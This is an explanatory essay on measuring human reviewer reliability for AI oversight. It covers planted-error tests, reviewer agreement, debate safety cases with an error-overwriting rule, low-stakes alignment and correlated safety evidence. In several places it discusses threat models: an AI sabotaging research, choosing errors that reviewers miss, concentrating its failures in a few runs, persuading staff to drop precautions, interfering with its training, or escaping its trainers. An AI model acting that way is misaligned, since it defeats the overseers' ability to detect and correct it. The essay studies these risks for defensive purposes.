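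Even a correct answer key stops being useful once the answers leak. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original human fix for some SWE-bench Verified problems. If reviewers use an AI assistant that has been exposed to the answers, they will do better on the test than on new work.

### How many errors does a test need?

A reviewer who catches all of 20 planted errors may still miss quite a lot. If the true miss rate is m and each error has the same independent chance of getting through, the probability of no misses in n errors is (1 − m)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the value of m at which this probability falls to 5%. For all but small samples, that is very close to:

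upper bound on the miss rate ≈ 3 / n

| Planted errors, all caught | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
|---|---|
| 20 | about 14% |
| 50 | about 6% |
| 100 | about 3% |
| 300 | about 1% |
| 3,000 | about 0.1% |

An upper bound of 1% on the miss rate requires about 300 planted errors with no misses. With one miss, the bound rises to about 4.7/n, where n is the number of planted errors, so reaching 1% requires more than 470.

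The bound covers only errors like those in the test. If the 300 errors are split evenly among ten types, the bound for any one type rises to about 10%. Showing that reviewers miss less than 1% of the errors of each type would take about 3,000 planted errors.

Waiting for natural errors takes far longer than planting them. If 1% of outputs are bad, it takes about 30,000 outputs to get 300 errors, and someone has to find all 300 independently of the reviewer. At ten minutes per output, the reviewer alone would need 5,000 hours. Planting errors at a higher rate saves time, but people usually catch a larger share of errors when errors are common, so the test may overestimate the reviewer's reliability in ordinary work.

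### Why agreement is not accuracy

Organisations without an answer key often measure how much their reviewers agree. When two reviewers give opposite verdicts on the same output, one of them must be wrong, so if they agree on a share A of outputs, their average accuracy is at most (1 + A) / 2. The two NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers, so their average accuracy was at most about 87.5%, assuming that each paper had one right decision.

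Agreement between reviewers is a much weaker measure of reliability, because both can be wrong about the same output. Two reviewers who agree on 80% of outputs could have an average accuracy anywhere from 10% to 90%.

High agreement is also easy to reach when errors are rare. Two people who each reject a random 5% of outputs without reading them will agree 90.5% of the time, and each will catch about 5% of the errors. Statistics such as Cohen's kappa correct for agreement expected by chance, and would be about zero here. But they can't correct for mistakes that reviewers share, such as a false belief that everyone in a field holds.

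Comparing the specific errors that two reviewers find is more useful. Suppose one reviewer finds 40 real errors, the other finds 30 in the same work, and 24 of these are errors they both found. The first reviewer found 24 of the second's 30, which suggests that the first catches 80% of errors and that the work contains about 50. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations from repeated captures.

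This estimate assumes that the two reviewers' misses are independent. If the pile also contains 50 errors that neither reviewer can detect, the first reviewer's true catch rate is 40%, but no one could tell that from the two lists.

### Planted errors and real ones

An expert who writes a flawed proof will probably include a mistake that a person would make, but current AI systems make different mistakes. In Scientific American's *As AI keeps improving, mathematicians struggle to foretell their own future*, the mathematician Daniel Litt describes models that exaggerate what a published result proves or bury a crucial mistake in a tedious calculation. Mohammed Abouzaid, a member of the team behind the First Proof problems, says that nobody who understood the terms would make some of the mistakes he has seen.

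Planted errors could be easier or harder to catch than real ones. An inserted sentence may stand out because its style differs from the surrounding text, but a researcher who wants a difficult test may plant subtler errors than an AI usually makes. Recchia and colleagues acknowledge that inserting flaws is somewhat artificial, and that deceptive models, or models trained in debate, might make different kinds of error.

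Their medical set uses the models' own mistakes, which partly avoids this problem. But 72% of its solutions are flawed, far more than a doctor would expect from a useful tool.

An organisation could measure the gap in its own work by planting errors among ordinary outputs, then having experts thoroughly recheck a random sample of everything the reviewers judged. If reviewers caught 80% of the planted errors but only half of the real ones the experts found, managers would know not to rely on the 80% figure. The experts would still miss some real errors, so even the lower figure could be too high.

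### Searching for a reviewer's worst cases

Random samples tend to leave out rare types of error. Suppose one error in 1,000 belongs to a type that reviewers always miss. A random sample of 300 errors has a 26% chance of containing at least one of that type. But an AI that chooses its errors could make that type every time.

Testers can look for such blind spots by trying many kinds of error, noting which ones the reviewers miss, and creating more of the same kind. Results from FindTheFlaws suggest starting with arguments that reach a true conclusion by bad reasoning.

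However, errors that reviewers miss by chance can look like a blind spot. If reviewers have an 80% chance of catching each error, they will miss about 20 out of 100. Testers need to confirm a suspected blind spot with new examples of the same type of error, preferably using reviewers who didn't take part in the search.

When testers search for a blind spot and find none, the 3/n bound doesn't apply, because the errors they try are not a random sample of those an AI might choose. They have learned only that they couldn't find a blind spot with the skill and time they had.

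### Where measurement ends

Researchers can sometimes measure a reviewer's reliability on questions that nobody has answered yet. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) introduced 68 mathematical problems that were still open in August 2026. The problems are written in Lean, a formal language for proofs, and an AI system has to prove or disprove each one. If a system succeeds, Lean can confirm its proof. Researchers could then compare that result with the verdicts of mathematicians who had judged the same argument in prose.

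Much AI research has no such test. If the best specialists conclude from a set of experiments that an AI system is safe, there may be no better expert to consult, no program that can check the conclusion, and no outcome to compare it with until after the system is in use. Researchers can still measure whether the specialists agree with one another, whether they give the same verdict a month later, and whether they change their minds when they have more time. These checks can reveal careless or inconsistent judgement, but not a mistake that all the specialists would make however long they worked.

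Sandwiching experiments get around this by testing people who know less than the available experts and using the experts' answers as the ground truth. To apply the results to the experts, researchers have to assume that a method which helps novices with questions experts can answer will also help experts with questions nobody can answer. They can't test that assumption directly until someone finds a better way to judge the experts' work.

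## When can human reliability be assumed without measuring it?

When nobody can measure how often reviewers are wrong, a developer can still assume a limit on human error and use it to argue that an AI system is safe, but the argument is only as strong as that assumption. Researchers at the UK's AI Security Institute have worked through a detailed example for an AI trained by debate.

### The "good human input" assumption

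A *safety case* lays out the reasons and evidence for believing that people can safely use a system in a particular way. Buhl and colleagues sketch one for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by producing false results. They don't think anyone can make a strong case of this kind yet. The sketch makes four main claims:

1. Training has taught the AI to play the debate game well.
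2. The game rewards correct answers, so an AI that plays it well is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. The error rate stays low once the AI is in use, because the developer keeps training it.
4. The AI can't cause an unacceptable outcome at that error rate.

The second claim involves human judgement. Nobody can check all of the AI's research answers directly, so the sketch compares debate with an imaginary procedure that lays out every possible argument and counterargument and has a judge decide every final point. This procedure would take far too long to run, so debate is meant to reach the same answer by following a single path through the arguments. But if judges are systematically wrong about the final points, the full procedure gives wrong answers, and a debate that imitates it perfectly will repeat them.

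The sketch therefore assumes *good human input*, meaning that judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they judge in the debate. Because the judge in training is a model that imitates people, both people's systematic errors and the errors added by the imitation must be limited.

Buhl and colleagues suggest testing people's verdicts in fields such as mathematics, where researchers can verify the answers, and looking for known biases in other fields. They note that results from mathematics may not carry over, that people may have biases nobody knows about, and that it's unclear how low systematic error has to be. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest parts of the case to establish.

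A reader of UK AISI's forum version of the sketch asked why people shouldn't supervise the AI directly if we can assume good human input. The reply was that debate gives the judge an easier job, because an AI points out the flaws and the judge decides only one small point. The assumption therefore doesn't require that people can judge a whole research paper.

The sketch also covers only conceptual and empirical questions about AI research and development, not questions that involve value judgements. Buhl and colleagues expect this to reduce moral and emotional bias, though they still expect cognitive biases and failures of reasoning. The restriction may reduce bias less than they hope. Irving, a co-author of the sketch, has said that "people love to be optimistic that new safety schemes might work". Whether a new safety scheme works is an empirical question about AI, so the sketch covers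 it, and a company would very much want to ask its research agent about it.

### A limit on errors in unknown places

*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a UK AISI post from May 2025, proposes the more modest assumption that people are systematically wrong on at most a fraction ε (epsilon) of the questions drawn from some distribution μ (mu), which describes how often each question comes up. Nobody needs to know which questions people get wrong. If there are 10,000 equally common questions and ε is 1%, people may be wrong about up to 100 of them.

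The post then changes the rules of debate so that a claim has to survive errors of this kind. One AI, Alice, argues that the claim is true, and a sceptical AI, Bob, tries to refute it:

1. Bob chooses a rule that marks certain questions.
2. The marked questions may make up at most a fraction ε of the questions drawn from μ.
3. Whenever the debate puts a marked question to a person, Bob can replace the person's answer with any answer he likes.
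4. All other human answers stand.

Bob can change the answers to 100 of the 10,000 questions without showing that anyone made a mistake. If people are wrong about 100 questions, he can correct exactly those, so a false claim that depended on human error will lose. But he can also overwrite correct answers, so a claim wins only if Alice has an argument that holds up whichever 100 answers Bob changes.

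Suppose Alice is defending a true claim and every human answer supports it. Whether she wins depends on how much evidence she can spare:

| Alice's argument | Answers she needs | Answers left after Bob overwrites up to 100 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chain of 3 answers, all of which must hold | 3 | 0 | Alice loses |
| A majority of 150 answers | 76 | 50 | Alice loses |
| A majority of 500 answers | 251 | 400 | Alice wins |

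Human errors can also hurt a true claim before Bob does anything. If people were already wrong about 100 of the 500 questions in the last row, and Bob overwrote another 100, Alice would still win with the remaining 300 answers. But an argument has to allow for both the human errors and Bob's changes.

This result assumes Alice and Bob have unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, Bob could only use rules he can describe efficiently, and according to the post, it is unclear how much of the result would still hold.

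Someone also has to hold Bob to the rule he chose. The post suggests saving a copy of him at the start, as in cross-examination, and asking the copy whether to reject each human answer. Testers can first test the copy on questions sampled from μ. If ε is 1%, it should reject about 10 or fewer out of 1,000. However, the copy must have worked out in advance which questions to reject, which could be very hard.

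### Ordinary questions and steered questions

The 1% limit means little unless we specify whether it applies to the questions people ordinarily get or to the ones trained debaters end up asking them. The two sets of questions can be very different, because a debater who wants to win has a reason to steer towards questions people get wrong.

Suppose people err on 1% of ordinary questions, but a debate steers half of its questions into that 1%. People get all of the steered questions wrong. If the other half are ordinary, they get 1% of those wrong too, so they err on about half of everything they are asked. More generally, if s is the share of questions that the debate steers into the bad fraction ε:

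error rate in the debate = s + (1 − s) × ε

Even if the debate steers only a tenth of its questions, the error rate is 10.9%, almost 11 times the ordinary rate. The post therefore warns that a low error rate on ordinary questions doesn't make a debate safe.

In principle, Bob can defend against steering by overwriting the 1% of answers that are bad, if he can identify them. But the questions that debates produce may be so strange that nearly all of them fall within 1% of the ordinary distribution. Bob can then overwrite almost every answer, so true claims lose along with false ones. Limiting him to 1% of the debate's own questions would prevent this, but we would then have to assume that people answer 99% of those questions correctly. Their accuracy on ordinary questions is little evidence for that.

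A cap on steering would limit how often people err. *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) uses such a cap, called σ-smoothness, for a different problem. Adapted to debate, it would require that no group of questions comes up more than 1/σ times as often as it ordinarily does. If people ordinarily err on a fraction ε of questions, they would then err on at most ε/σ of the debate's questions. For example, with an ordinary error rate of 1% and a cap of ten times the ordinary frequency, they would err on at most 10%. The steered example would break this cap because the bad questions come up about 50 times as often as usual.

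Enforcing a cap requires knowing both distributions. Developers can always observe what their trained debaters ask, but they may not know the ordinary distribution.

Wei Dai, a frequent critic of alignment proposals on the forum, worries that debate could, by accident or on purpose, confront judges with kinds of questions they have never considered. Judges may then give confused answers, or may need a lot of time and philosophical reflection to give good ones. Irving broadly agreed, and said in the discussion of UK AISI's sketch that he wanted protocols that report uncertainty when a debate's questions differ too much from ordinary ones. If the most important questions are all unusual, such a protocol will often give no answer, and developers may prefer a less cautious method.

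Irving is fairly hopeful that this would still leave enough useful questions. His analogy is Newtonian physics, which fails under extreme conditions but works well within the range where people have tested it. An AI could argue that an answer relies on a theory outside its tested range, even if people couldn't follow the better theory. Wei Dai doubts that philosophy works this way. He says we can see that some formal theories of reasoning and decision-making fail on certain questions, but we can't state exactly where they are right. The judges then wouldn't know when to distrust themselves, and an adversary could exploit that.

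### Can anyone check the limit?

Wei Dai also asked how anyone could verify ε by experiment when many of the questions have no ground truth. Irving gave two answers.

The first is to give some questions to larger teams with more expertise and time, and compare their answers with those of the original judges. This requires knowing μ, and it can't reveal errors that both groups make.

Irving's second answer is for developers to raise ε until debate stops making useful progress on their task, then lower it a little. He admits that this option "isn't amazing". It gives as much protection as possible without making the method useless, but no evidence that the protection is sufficient. If debate stops being useful when ε reaches 2%, and people are actually wrong about 5% of the questions, the developers would settle just below 2% with no warning that this is too low.

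Another objection is that the overwrite rule may defeat almost every claim. Wei Dai imagines a debate about whether a particular computer program will eventually stop, with the human judge replaced by an oracle that gives the correct answer for every computer program. Bob could overwrite every oracle answer that bears on the program being debated, because those answers concern a tiny fraction of all possible programs. Alice would win only if she could prove the answer without the oracle.

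Human judgement may have the same problem. Alice's 500 answers survived in the earlier example because they made up 5% of all the questions. The judgements that bear on one AI experiment are surely a far smaller share of everything a person could be asked, so Bob could overwrite all of them. Irving's reply did not address this example. I think this is a serious problem for the proposal unless μ covers a narrow field, though it threatens the proposal's usefulness more than its safety.

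Another commenter, Roger Dearnaley, thinks a single error rate is too simple to describe people. They make more mistakes when they are tired, rushed, stressed or being manipulated, and their skills vary. Some of these conditions cause mostly random errors, while manipulation can push errors in a predictable direction. A judge who meets the 1% limit in the morning might not meet it after eight hours of debates. Dearnaley would prefer AI systems that study human error and correct for it, but such an AI would already have to share human goals closely enough to want to do this research well.

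### When a small error rate is enough

If the limit does hold and the trained AI is wrong only 1% of the time, whether that is safe depends on how much harm the errors can do. Christiano (2021), in *Low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if we care very little about any small number of decisions. Developers can then keep training the AI on its recent decisions and correct its behaviour before the damage adds up. This works only if the AI can't quickly corrupt the training or seize control of resources.

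Let ρ (rho) be the most that one decision can cost, T the number of decisions, and k the delay, in decisions, before the developer can train on the latest data. If the developer could score every decision perfectly, Christiano's aim is to keep the total loss, compared with a fully aligned AI, to roughly:

ρ × k × √T

The average loss per decision shrinks over time because √T grows more slowly than T. The proof covers simple learning problems but not neural networks, though Christiano expects something similar to hold for them.

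Human reliability matters because real developers can't score decisions perfectly. If training leaves the AI wrong on a fraction ε′ of decisions, Buhl and colleagues add a second term:

ρ × ε′ × T

More training on the same flawed verdicts doesn't remove this loss, and it grows in proportion to the number of decisions. Taking ρ as 1, k as 10 and ε′ as 1%, and ignoring constant factors:

| Decisions | Loss while the AI adapts | Loss from errors that remain |
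|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 1 million | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 100 million | 100,000 | 1 million |

Retraining makes a bounded error rate tolerable only if the errors people keep missing do little harm. Christiano warns that a situation can get much worse "in a thousand tiny pieces", none of which people understand.

Buhl and colleagues try to design a low-stakes setting. The research agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, runs for a fixed period such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The developer then resets the data centre. Since nobody knows which errors the judges miss, they assume that every error is as harmful as a hostile AI could make it, and argue that successful sabotage would take many errors.

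Suppose an agent takes 500 actions in a run, and each has an independent 1% chance of being bad. An average run then contains five bad actions. The chance that a run contains enough bad actions for sabotage is less than one in a million if sabotage takes 20, but over 99% if it takes only one.

However, bad actions could average 1% and still be concentrated in a few runs. An agent could behave perfectly for 99 runs, then make all 500 of its actions in the hundredth run bad. UK AISI's research agenda describes an AI that strategically controls its failures as the worst case for safety. Resetting the data centre makes it harder for the AI to coordinate across runs, but Buhl and colleagues acknowledge that copies of the same system might coordinate without communicating.

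In the forum discussion, one author agreed that the low-stakes claim is the weakest part of the sketch. The AI might persuade staff to abandon the precautions, or interfere with its own training inside the data centre.

### Rare and irreversible acts

If a single act can cause a disaster, the situation is by definition not low-stakes, so the fourth claim of the safety case fails. The third claim fails too, because training the AI after a disaster doesn't undo it, and the disaster may be that the AI escapes from the people who train it.

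Plaut and colleagues point out that nearly all of learning theory assumes that no single mistake does too much harm. The usual guarantees are about the average loss, which can become tiny while the total risk stays high. An AI with a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe at each of 1,000 independent decisions has a 63% chance of causing at least one.

One paper studies an AI that can ask a human mentor what to do. It proves that, in general, an AI that asks less and less often is nearly guaranteed to cause a catastrophe in the worst case. The AI can do much better if the mentor's behaviour is simple enough to learn and what is safe in one situation is usually safe in similar ones. It then acts alone in familiar situations and asks for help in unfamiliar ones. Over time, it needs help on a shrinking share of decisions, and its total chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's.

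This is a stronger guarantee than a low average error rate, but it assumes the mentor is reliable. If the mentor overlooks a certain danger, the AI can learn to overlook it too. Plaut and colleagues argue that high-stakes systems need a mentor who is almost always safe, and that if no such person exists, perhaps nobody should build the application.

Buhl and colleagues suggest ways to extend their argument to high stakes, though they are far from confident in them. Developers could have the AIs debate proposed actions before the agent takes them. People might also be less likely to miss severe errors than trivial ones, which would make the remaining errors fairly harmless. That seems plausible for accidental errors, but an AI that chooses its errors would look for severe ones that people miss.

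### Sound verdicts and a false conclusion

Reviewers can judge every piece of evidence correctly and still reach a false overall conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers that all assume the same wrong theory. The problem affects *overall safety assessments*, which combine many studies to estimate how likely the next AI system is to be secretly pursuing its own goals.

Suppose a system passes five safety tests, and reviewers correctly judge that each test would miss an unsafe system 20% of the time. If the tests' errors are independent, all five would miss an unsafe system 0.032% of the time.

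But suppose all five tests rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, and there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong. If it is wrong, every unsafe system passes every test. If it is right, each test independently misses about 11% of unsafe systems. Each test still has an overall miss rate of 20%, so the reviewers were right about each one. Yet an unsafe system passes all five tests about 10% of the time, more than 300 times as often as the reviewers would calculate. Five more tests based on the same theory would make the evidence look much stronger but would hardly lower this miss rate.

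Correlation can also come from sources other than shared theories. AI research agents may share training data and weights (the numbers that determine a model's behaviour), and human reviewers share biases. Bowkis and colleagues therefore expect AI-written research to be more correlated than human research. They also expect there to be more of it, which makes the connections harder to find.

Checking that each pair of studies is independent isn't enough either. Suppose two tests are each wrong half the time, independently, and a third is wrong whenever the first two are both wrong or both right. Any two of the three are independent, but all three are wrong together a quarter of the time, twice as often as they would be if they were fully independent.

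Debate doesn't currently solve this, because it breaks a claim into steps of a deductive argument, whereas the pieces of a safety assessment are probabilities that depend on one another. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, diagrams of how uncertain claims depend on each other, as one technique that might help. These can only include dependencies that somebody has thought of. A developer could instead rely on a few decisive studies, which would leave fewer dependencies to model. But if an AI picks the studies, the developer has to trust its judgement about which ones matter.
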